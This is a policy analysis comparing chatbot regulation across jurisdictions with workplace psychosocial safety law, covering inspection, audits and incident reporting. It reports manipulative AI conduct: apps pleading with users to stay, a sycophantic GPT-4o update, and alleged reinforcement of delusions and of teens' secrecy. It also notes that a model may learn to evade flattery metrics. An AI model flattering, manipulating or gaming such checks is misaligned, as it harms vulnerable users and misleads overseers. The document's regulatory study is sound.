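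The ban applies to adults as well as children, and to the effects of a practice as well as its purpose. But the threshold of significant harm is hard to meet for the behaviours in the hazard register. A companion app that begs a user to stay is plainly trying to manipulate him, and he may stay because of it. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, however, the pleading kept users for less than an extra minute, which is not significant harm. Any harm would come from many such exchanges over time.

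Krook (2025) makes a similar objection in *Manipulation and the AI Act*. The Act can cover cumulative harm, but Krook doubts that it will prevent harm from long conversations in which a chatbot reinforces someone's low mood over months through remarks that each seem insignificant. Like Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, he also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI helps much. To enforce the ban, a regulator would need evidence from many conversations, but the ban itself doesn't require companies to collect any.

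The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to assess and reduce the risk of "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that the code singles out. However, the code focuses mainly on the manipulation of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, for instance in an election. This focus, like that of Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, does not fit the case of a chatbot that makes one person dependent on it.

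The code also requires signatories to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's mental health, to the European Commission's AI Office. A developer might therefore have to report a mental breakdown linked to its model, even though the code doesn't clearly require it to test for emotional dependence.

### Australia and China

Australia's main rules for chatbots are in an industry code under its Online Safety Act. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approves and enforces the code. According to Fraser and colleagues, a provider must assess in writing the risk that its system will generate restricted material, such as pornography, self-harm content or instructions for violence. The provider must check users' ages and restrict access if the risk is high, and can choose between age checks and safeguards in the product if the risk is medium. Penalties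 can reach A$49.9 million.

This assessment is structured like a hazard assessment but covers different hazards. A very sycophantic chatbot could be rated low risk because flattery is not restricted material. For the highest-risk systems, the code also gives priority to keeping children out, which is isolation in the hierarchy of controls, over fixing the product. Fraser and colleagues think the assessment could be improved, since the code allows for further guidance that could add unhealthy relationships to it.

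The Digital Duty of Care that Parliament passed in November 2026 could go further than guidance because it covers foreseeable harm from a service's features and specifically mentions emotional intimacy that fosters a child's dependence. How much further it goes will depend on what the regulator requires companies to document.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed the most direct rules on dependence. Its draft measures on human-like interactive services would forbid emotional manipulation and require providers to watch for signs of dependence. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave when they ask, and pass anyone who mentions suicide to a human operator. They would also have to carry out a safety assessment when they launch such a service or reach a million registered users.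 The draft deals with pressure on users to stay when they try to leave more plainly than any of the Western laws. But providers would have to analyse people's emotions in private conversations to spot dependence, and the safety assessments would go to a government that also censors what chatbots may discuss.

### The regimes against the hazard method

The table compares these rules with the steps workplace safety law requires. "Controls at source" means changes to how the chatbot behaves, rather than warnings, referrals or age checks.

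| Regime | Who identifies the hazards | Risk assessment | Controls at source | Incident reporting | Review | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve state laws, shared requirements | Legislature | No | Partly, mostly for minors | No | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Legislature | No | Suicide and self-harm content, and sexually explicit material for minors | Yearly count of referrals | No | No |
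| California SB 1119 | Legislature and operator | Yes, for children | Yes, for children | From the public only | Before substantial changes | Auditors, from 2029 |
| New York S9051B | Legislature and attorney general | No | Yes, for minors | From the public only | No | No routine inspection |
| EU manipulation ban | Legislature | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely | No | No | National authorities |
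| EU code of practice | Code and developer | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes | Yes, serious incidents | Yes | AI Office and outside evaluators |
| Australian eSafety code | Code, by type of content | Yes | Partly | Complaints and yearly reports | Yes | Regulator's inquiries |
| Australian Digital Duty of Care | Company | Yes | Yes | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| China, December 2025 draft | Regulator | Yes | Yes | Partly | At major changes | Yes |

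Workplace law would have a "yes" in every column, for every adult worker and every foreseeable hazard. The EU code comes closest to that, but it covers a kind of manipulation that has little to do with companionship. SB 1119 covers the right behaviours, but only for users under 18.

Fraser and colleagues sort the same rules by purpose. "Locks and blocks" keep vulnerable people out or stop particular outputs. Relational measures deal with an unhealthy relationship between user and chatbot, and accountability measures let outsiders check what the company does. They found that no regime combined all three well. Australia was strong on locks and accountability and weak on relationships, while OpenAI's voluntary policies were the most advanced on relationships, with little transparency and no outside enforcement. (One of the three researchers has an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner,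 which they disclose.)

Their study predates SB 1119, which does combine all three: age checks and time limits, rules on romance and reliance, and audits. They would probably still find the bill too narrow. They object to risk regulation itself, because a company can manage each listed risk and still keep its power over people who rely on it emotionally. They want companies to have a general duty to take reasonable care and act in users' best interests, in addition to the specific rules.

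This objection is weaker against the workplace model than against the laws studied. Safety law already starts with a general duty and treats codes and lists as ways of meeting it, so an employer that has addressed all fourteen listed hazards can still be liable for one that isn't listed. A duty to act in users' best interests would be new, though, because safety law requires a business not to harm people but otherwise lets it profit from them.

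### What incident reporting would need

In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published definitions that help to decide what a company should report. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This use of "hazard" overlaps with the term in safety law, but the OECD uses it to sort reports, so it works rather like the category "near miss".

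GPT-4o's faulty update was a hazard in this sense from the day OpenAI released it. It was also an incident if it led to an injury, but that might take years to establish. A system that accepted only reports of incidents would have received no reports of the update in April 2025, when they would have been most useful. Australian safety law already requires businesses to report some dangerous events that injure nobody, such as an uncontrolled escape of gas.

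Psychological injury is newer territory even at work. HFW's *New frontiers of psychosocial hazard reforms*, a law firm's briefing, explains that an amendment to Australia's model safety law on 4 December 2025 widened the duty to notify the regulator. It will cover:

- workplace incidents that result in psychological illness or injury
- psychological illness or injury linked to work that keeps someone away for 15 days or more
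- suicides and attempted suicides with a possible link to the workplace

Each state and territory must adopt the change before it applies there.

Two features of these reporting rules would suit chatbots. A business must report a suicide if a link is possible, without waiting for anyone to establish the cause. A payroll clerk can also verify a 15-day absence without a diagnosis.

Chatbot companies have no payroll records for their users, so they can't tell from a user's absence alone whether the person has lost interest, fallen ill or died. The trigger for reporting would have to be something the company learns in the ordinary course of business, such as a letter from a parent, a lawsuit, a coroner's request, or a message from a user saying that he is in hospital. Fraser and colleagues suggest that coroners begin recording whether chatbot conversations were connected with a suicide. That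 would catch cases the company never hears about or is unwilling to report.

Signs of distress are too common to report one at a time. If 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, one report per user per week would come to about 94 million a year. Totals broken down by model version would be more useful, because a regulator could see a jump after an update. Individual reports could be kept for known deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions. A developer should also report a hazard individually when it withdraws or urgently alters a model because of how the model behaves towards people.

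A useful report would also include which model and standing instructions were running, whether memory was on and which safeguards had triggered. An investigator could then rerun the conversation to check whether the fault recurs, if the company had kept the old version. Australian law requires whoever controls a workplace to leave the site of a serious incident undisturbed until an inspector arrives, and deleting a model after a death would destroy similar evidence.

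Under California's SB 1119, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of its chatbot must tell a parent, if it can, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The Act does not require the operator to keep the model or tell the attorney general. Members of the public can report incidents to the operator and, from 2028, complain to the attorney general. The state might therefore first learn of a death from the family, months after the company did.

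Companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet, since every report could end up as evidence against them in court.

### Lawsuits and consumer protection law

Most enforcement so far has come through older laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

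Some of the allegations match entries in the hazard register. Arizona claims that ChatGPT has at times discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told the chatbot (complaint summarised in Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict minors' use (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

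OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more safeguards, but conceded that no system is perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), but an order against OpenAI would not bind the maker of a companion app with a worse record. The Associated Press notes that the safety measures in Meta's August 2026 settlement, a US$18 billion agreement over teenagers' social media addiction, likewise applied only to Meta. A general duty would be the fairer way to set a standard for everyone.

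Consumer law is strongest when a company has misled people, so OpenAI's statements about safety matter as much as ChatGPT's behaviour. A developer that promised nothing might be harder to sue, although many of these laws also cover unfair conduct. Under safety law, by contrast, the case against either company would depend on what it had done to control the risk.

Opsahl reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should accept some bad things happening in return for the technology's benefits. "We refuse to accept that," she said. Safety law would not fully support either position. It allows some risk to remain after a business has done everything reasonably practicable, but the business must prove that it has done so, and the benefits of its product do not count as proof.

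One advantage of litigation over every chatbot statute so far is that once a case reaches the disclosure stage, the company must hand over internal documents, including ones it would never have put in a published risk assessment. But this happens years after the design decisions, and a settlement can end the case before outsiders see anything.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can demand documents without suing first. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders were part of a study, which could inform later enforcement but imposed no penalties. In October 2026 the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but about AI safety incidents more generally (CBS News, *FTC issues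 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), so the subpoenas are weak evidence of federal interest in flattery or dependence. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

### What an inspector would need to see

A factory inspector can enter the site, watch the press running and talk to its operator. An inspector of chatbots can open an account and chat with the app, as the researchers in Singapore did. This can show whether the app pleads with users who say goodbye, but not why it does so or how many users it happens to.

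For that the inspector would need several things that only a company holds.

| What to inspect | What it could show | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios, results and failed runs | Whether the company looked for the hazard | Model developer and app company |
| The released model, with its instructions and memory | Whether the tests match the product | App company |
| Reward signals used in training | Whether training favoured flattery or long sessions | Model developer |
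| Records of release decisions | Whether managers overruled testers' doubts | Whichever company made the decision |
| Session lengths and messages sent after a goodbye | How many people are exposed, and how heavily | App company |
| A sample of real conversations | What the tests missed | App company, with privacy safeguards |

California's SB 1119 gives auditors "all documentation reasonably necessary" to do their work, but no explicit right to query the model or read users' conversations. The operator can require them to read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Auditors must report whether the operator has established and followed policies that comply with the law, and describe how it tested its safeguards. An operator that follows compliant policies could therefore pass even if it tested its safeguards poorly.

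The operator also chooses and pays the auditor. One of two versions of the audit section prohibits the operator from making payment depend on the result, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which version applies. The attorney general receives a summary and needs a reason to request the full report, which stays confidential. The public receives a shorter summary.

Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. That probably excludes many specialist companion apps, including some that did badly in De Freitas and colleagues' tests. One estimate in the legislature's analysis puts the number of such apps in use worldwide at more than 100. The exemption reasonably spares start-ups the cost of an audit, but a small app can be more dangerous than a large one. The attorney general could instead test every app in the state with the same 200 goodbyes, for very little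 money, and send auditors to the ones that fail.

Inspectors have the most difficulty getting evidence when one company builds the app and another builds the model. California and New York both put their duties on the app's operator, which can hand over its instructions and chat logs but not the reward signals used to train the model, because it never had them. Australia's code partly addresses this by also covering platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and Microsoft's Azure marketplace. Fraser and colleagues explain that these platforms must handle complaints, report to the regulator and make customers agree to follow Australian law. A platform could tell an inspector which apps use a faulty model but could not explain how the model was trained, so the model's developer would need its own duty to answer questions.

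Real conversations are the most revealing evidence, but also the most private. Inspectors do not need to know who wrote them, so a company could remove names and let an inspector read a random sample on its premises, together with every conversation that triggered a particular safeguard. Some people might still be identifiable, since someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year has probably described their job, town and family. Users can also share their conversations directly, which is how Moore and colleagues obtained their logs. A regulator could accept conversations donated by users, or by the families of users who have died, without the company's permission.

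## What workplace experience shows about whether such duties work

Laws and inspections on psychosocial hazards at work have led employers to adopt more policies and plans. But there is little evidence that these laws and inspections improve working conditions, and no good evidence that they improve workers' health. Changes to the work itself can help when employers make them.

Many laws impose such duties, but little research has evaluated them. Potter, Jamieson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of national work-related psychosocial risk management policies*, found only 26 publications from 2001 to 2021 that evaluated such policies, and half of those were reviews or commentaries with no participants.

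### Laws and company policies

Weissbrodt, Arial and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing psychosocial risks at work*, describe an "impact ladder" for judging an inspection. On the first three steps, people in the company learn about a hazard, take it more seriously and put more effort into managing it. The next two steps are safer ways of working and lower exposure, and the last two are fewer injuries and illnesses, and better health. The evidence that psychosocial regulation works gets weaker higher up the ladder.

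*The impact of national legislation on psychosocial risks on organisational action plans* (Jain, Torres and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 European countries that had specific law on stress or psychosocial risks with 16 that did not. It combined a 2014 survey of 35,765 workplaces with a 2015 survey of 24,702 employees. Written plans to prevent stress were more common in the countries with specific law. Where more employers had plans, workers reported slightly more support and control over their work, but the demands on them were no lower and they reported slightly more stress.

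Employers may have adopted plans because their staff were already under strain, and the surveys cannot show which came first. Jain and colleagues still see the results as support for specific laws, because the extra control and support went with less stress only in countries that had such laws. But the direct correlation between such laws and reported stress was almost zero (−0.01). The classification of countries is also rough. It reflects the law in December 2021, but the Swedish rules the researchers cite took effect in 2016, after both surveys.

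Compliance can be poor even where the duty is clear. German employers must include psychosocial factors in their risk assessments, but *Consideration of psychosocial factors in workplace risk assessments* (Beck and Lenhardt, 2019) found that only 21 per cent of 6,500 companies did so. Large companies were much more likely to comply. Chatbots should be easier to regulate in this respect, because a few large developers supply the models behind many products and a regulator could ask each of them for its assessment.

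Britain's Management Standards, introduced in 2004, have a similar record. A 2011 evaluation by Mellor and colleagues, cited in *Labour inspections and the prevention of psychosocial risks at work* (Weissbrodt and Giauque, 2017), reported that national survey scores for psychosocial working conditions had not changed since the Standards began. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the scores would otherwise have got worse. The Standards are voluntary, and few employers use them. In a 2023 survey of 438 organisations, cited in *Health and Safety Executive Management Standards*, 20 per cent used them, although 58 per cent carried out some kind of risk assessment or stress audit.

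### Inspections in Switzerland and Norway

Weissbrodt, Arial and colleagues surveyed 185 Swiss companies shortly before an inspector's visit and again a year later, along with 161 companies that had no visit. The inspected companies managed safety better, felt more able to deal with psychosocial risks and were more willing to try. They were also more likely to adopt written rules on these risks or a procedure for resolving conflicts. But the visits did not generally improve work organisation, schedules or staffing, or give employees more say. One person answered for each company, and the study did not measure health.

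In a Norwegian trial, researchers randomly assigned home-care services in 96 municipalities to an inspection, a workshop led by inspectors, or neither (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024, *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*).

Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022) report in *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk* that inspectors found breaches in 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited, with an average of seven in each. Afterwards, 97 per cent of the managers who responded said they had made improvements or planned to. But 81 per cent of managers whose services had received neither an inspection nor a workshop said the same, which suggests that such statements are a poor guide to what actually changes.

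The trial found no effect on sick leave, workers' self-reported health or a wide range of working conditions. A year after the inspections, the estimated effect on mental distress was an increase of 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the margin of error allowed for a reduction of at most 0.06 points. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely. The sick leave results are much less certain. For days off with a psychological diagnosis, the margin of error ranged from a fall of about two-thirds to more than a tripling.

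Only 42 per cent of employees answered the first survey, and 65 per cent of those had dropped out by the end. The pandemic also began a few months after the inspections, so managers may have had no time to carry out their plans.

Other studies are only slightly more encouraging. Weissbrodt and Giauque reviewed 25 publications on inspection and psychosocial risk. They counted four with positive outcomes, two with possibly positive outcomes, four with mixed outcomes and ten with poor or no outcomes. Some of the better results came from Nordic countries, where inspectors made repeated visits, interviewed groups of employees and discussed problems with employers. Several of the assessments, both good and bad, were not based on data.

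Inspection seems to work better for physical hazards than for psychosocial ones. Weissbrodt and Giauque cite a systematic review which found that inspection reduces injuries in the long term. Garshol and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly because an inspector can see whether a guardrail is missing, but cannot easily see whether two managers are giving a nurse conflicting instructions. A chatbot's plea to stay is more like the missing guardrail, because an inspector can check for it by saying goodbye to the chatbot. Gradual encouragement of dependence is harder to detect, like the conflicting instructions.

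### Changes to the work itself

Psychosocial hazards may still be controllable where laws and inspections have had poor results. *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment* (Aust, Møller and colleagues, 2023) summarised 52 systematic reviews covering 957 studies of changes employers had made to how work was organised. The evidence varied with the type of change.

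| Change | Quality of evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| More say over working hours and shifts | Strong | Better work-life balance; less consistent effects on health |
| More control over tasks or how work is organised | Moderate | Better health in some studies |
| Better communication and support, or involving staff in solving problems | Moderate | Better working conditions or well-being |
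| New approaches to dementia care | Moderate | Some improvement in care workers' knowledge, stress, burnout or job satisfaction |
| Violence prevention in health care | Low | Less violence |
| Leadership training | Contradictory | Unclear |

"Strong" here describes how consistent and well designed the research was, not how much people benefited. Aust and colleagues also found strong evidence on measures against burnout. Giving workers more control tended to help more when the aim was to improve their well-being than when it was to improve the company's finances. Developers also change their models for both well-being and financial reasons, so an update that makes a chatbot cheaper to run deserves as much testing for psychological harm as one meant to make it safer.

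The evidence does not show that redesigning work is always more effective than helping individuals. In *Effects of organisational-level interventions at work on employees' health*, a review of 39 studies, Montano, Hoven and Siegrist (2014) noted that existing trials did not fully support many researchers' belief that organisational changes had longer-lasting effects. The hierarchy of controls is still a sensible starting point for psychosocial hazards, but a regulator should require evidence that a particular control works.

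### Training people instead of changing the work

Many employers choose measures that leave the work as it is. Mellor and colleagues found that British organisations most often responded to the Management Standards with staff training and assistance programmes, rather than by redesigning work as the authorities recommended. Jain and colleagues suspect that the same preference explains why stress plans did not reduce the demands on workers.

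Programmes such as resilience training, mindfulness and well-being apps may do little good. Fleming (2024), in *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, used survey data on 46,336 British workers in 233 organisations to compare people who had taken part in such programmes with people who had not. Participants "appear no better off", in words quoted by SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Dr Fleming’s well-being research has generated controversy, as it should* (2024). The study compared workers at one point in time, so the programmes could have helped people who were more stressed to begin with. Employers would still need better evidence than this to rely on the programmes.

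Resilience training is popular partly because employers can offer it without hiring anyone or reducing workloads. Research may reinforce this preference. Burdorf (2023), in *How to improve intervention research on the psychosocial work environment?*, points out that a randomised trial is easier to run for a health app than for a change to the workplace. As a result, there is more evidence for individual measures, and the World Health Organization's guidelines recommend more of them than workplace changes.

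For chatbots, the equivalent is using warnings, break reminders and digital literacy lessons to teach users to resist flattery. Developers can avoid this mistake more easily than employers because they control the model centrally. A hospital that wants to give nurses more control has to reorganise every ward, while a developer can change how its chatbot answers everyone with one update. The developer can also test the new version against the old one as easily as it can test a warning banner, so the evidence need not be mostly about measures aimed at users.

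The financial incentive is harder to remove, because a banner costs the developer almost nothing while a less flattering model might lose customers. A regulator could use conversation logs to check whether flattery had fallen, and reject figures on how many users had read the banner's advice.

### Audits that favour paperwork

Many companies have outside auditors certify their safety management against an international standard. *Making work environment auditable* (2011), a study by Danish researchers, examined what happens when those audits have to cover psychosocial risks. It found that certified systems prioritise facts a company can demonstrate to outsiders. As a result, they may leave out psychosocial factors and do not necessarily deal with the most urgent problems.

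Later research found much the same. Hohnen and Hasle (2018), in *Third party audits of the psychosocial work environment*, found that external auditors' reports did not cover psychosocial issues and that the auditors did not use their strongest instrument, a formal finding that the company fails to meet the standard. *’What’s in an Audit’?*, a study of two Danish municipalities, found that auditors' methods varied considerably even under the same standard. It also reports that audits tend to examine procedures instead of the problems people have at work.

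Government inspectors can also focus on procedures, as nine of the 25 publications that Weissbrodt and Giauque reviewed described. An inspector who asks only whether a company has assessed the risk of exhaustion can get a satisfactory answer even when a union representative knows that a team is exhausted.

A chatbot company could pass a similar audit with a policy against emotional dependence, a good benchmark score and a count of the times it displayed a helpline number. None of these would show whether the product keeps lonely people from going to bed. California's planned audits carry some of this risk because they focus on policies and the company's own account of its tests.

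Chatbot audits could do better than workplace audits, mainly because auditors can read what a chatbot said to a user if the company kept the log and the law allows access. They can't go back and listen to what a supervisor said to a clerk.

But logs could recreate the old problem. Software can easily count flattering replies, so a developer may train its model until the count falls, and the model may learn to flatter people in ways the software misses. Auditors should therefore read some conversations themselves and be willing to fail a company even if its documents are in order.

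### Inspectors without the right training

Governments have traditionally recruited inspectors for their technical knowledge, and many inspectors know little about psychology. Some European countries had never inspected psychosocial risks before a joint campaign in 2012, according to Weissbrodt and Giauque. When Swedish authorities began hiring specialists in the human sciences, a cultural gap emerged between these specialists and the engineers. *Audit of psychosocial risk management systems* found that internal auditors in two Danish municipalities also knew little about psychosocial risks and that their personal preferences largely determined the audit results.

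An inspector of chatbots would need to understand how training can reward flattery and how an isolated person becomes attached to a product. Few people know both subjects well, so a regulator would probably need mixed teams of engineers and clinicians. It would also need shared examples of acceptable and unacceptable conversations, because clinicians often disagree about individual replies.

A shortage of experts matters less when one company controls the product. A labour inspectorate can visit only a fraction of workplaces, whereas a small team could examine the models that most chatbot users talk to. But if that team wrongly decides a model is too warm, the mistake will affect everyone who uses it.

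Weissbrodt and Giauque describe an approach that might help regulate the many small companies that build apps on other developers' models. To get petrol stations to protect their staff from robbery, the Swedish work environment authority negotiated with the large oil companies at the head of the supply chain instead of relying on visits to each station. Most of the franchised stations adopted preventive measures. A chatbot regulator could similarly ask a model developer to build safeguards into its model or to require safeguards in its contracts with app companies. This would not work for a model that anyone can download and modify.

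To give employers more help, Denmark has since 2020 let its inspectors offer a business a voluntary agreement when they suspect a complex problem, especially a psychosocial or ergonomic one. Jakobsen, Kjærgaard and colleagues report that 2,335 of the 3,183 enterprises they studied fulfilled such an agreement (*Enterprise Characteristics Were Associated With Adherence to a Dialog-based Inspection Practice*, 2025). That is a good completion rate, but it does not show that anyone's health improved.

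### The difficulty of proving cause

Even if a duty worked, it might be hard to tell. Garshol and colleagues point out that illness and sick leave have many causes, some outside work, and that one inspection may be too small a change to affect them. For this reason, the researchers who developed the impact ladder advise inspectorates to measure its first five steps and leave out illness and health. This advice is practical, but an inspectorate that follows it can report success without knowing whether anyone is healthier.

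A chatbot regulator would have some advantages over a workplace regulator. Developers can run randomised trials with far more people than the Norwegian researchers could recruit. Logs can show how the chatbot behaved and how long each person was exposed to it, whereas workplace studies mostly rely on people's memories and opinions. The regulator could therefore find out fairly quickly whether a new rule had reduced pressure on users who say goodbye, which is the fifth step of the ladder.

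The last two steps would still be difficult. Chat logs contain no diagnoses, and many people use more than one chatbot. The Norwegian researchers solved part of this problem by asking employees for permission to use official sick leave records, and 72 per cent of those who answered the first survey agreed. Researchers could ask chatbot users for similar permission, although people who have told a chatbot their secrets may be less willing to let anyone link their chats to their medical history.

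### The University of Technology Sydney notice

In September 2025, SafeWork NSW, the New South Wales safety regulator, showed that it could act on a psychosocial risk without waiting for an injury. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) was planning to cut about 400 jobs and had arranged to meet around 800 staff on 3 September. The day before, the regulator issued a prohibition notice, which orders a business to stop an activity. UTS had to cancel the meetings and delay publishing its proposal.

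The regulator considered the danger to some employees' mental health "serious and imminent", according to Pinsent Masons' *NSW safety regulator halts redundancy process because of psychosocial safety*. Betzien, Gillman and Gamlin (2025) wrote in *Recent developments in work health and safety law* that they knew of no earlier notice of this kind. Pillay's *SafeWork NSW and the High Court are reshaping redundancy* explains that the notice followed an anonymous complaint that the restructure could harm staff and that the consultation was inadequate.

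SafeWork NSW lifted the notice three days later, according to Culture Plus Consulting's *Psychosocial governance lessons from the UTS restructure that SafeWork NSW paused*. By then UTS had worked with the regulator and the staff's health and safety representatives. Pillay reports that the regulator was satisfied with changes to how the university would deliver its communications. According to HR Leader, the plans UTS published later that month included merging two faculties and discontinuing 167 courses.

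The notice changed how UTS told people about the job cuts but did not stop the restructure, although the National Tertiary Education Union (2025) called the notice a "major blow" to the cuts. Nobody has shown that it prevented any illness. A longer delay might itself have harmed staff by keeping them uncertain about their jobs.

Times Higher Education's *‘Irreconcilable’ pressures as watchdog derails UTS restructure* quotes the vice-chancellor, Andrew Parfitt, complaining that universities were in an "irreconcilable" position between state and federal workplace regulators and two higher education bodies. A three-day pause seems worthwhile for a better process, but his complaint about conflicting demands would apply to chatbots too. A safety regulator might tell a developer to look for signs of dependence in private conversations while a privacy regulator told it to stop reading them.

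A similar notice for chatbots could suspend an update. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update were in much the same position as the anonymous complainant in Sydney. If one of them had been able to alert a regulator with this power, the regulator could have paused the release before it reached the public. Such an order would also be easy to carry out, because developers control their chatbots centrally.

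An order to withdraw an established model would need more care, because it could badly upset users who are attached to the model. It might be better to order the developer to correct only one behaviour. "Serious and imminent" is also a difficult test for emotional dependence, which can take months to develop. For that hazard, a regulator would do better to set a deadline for improvement and then retest the chatbot.
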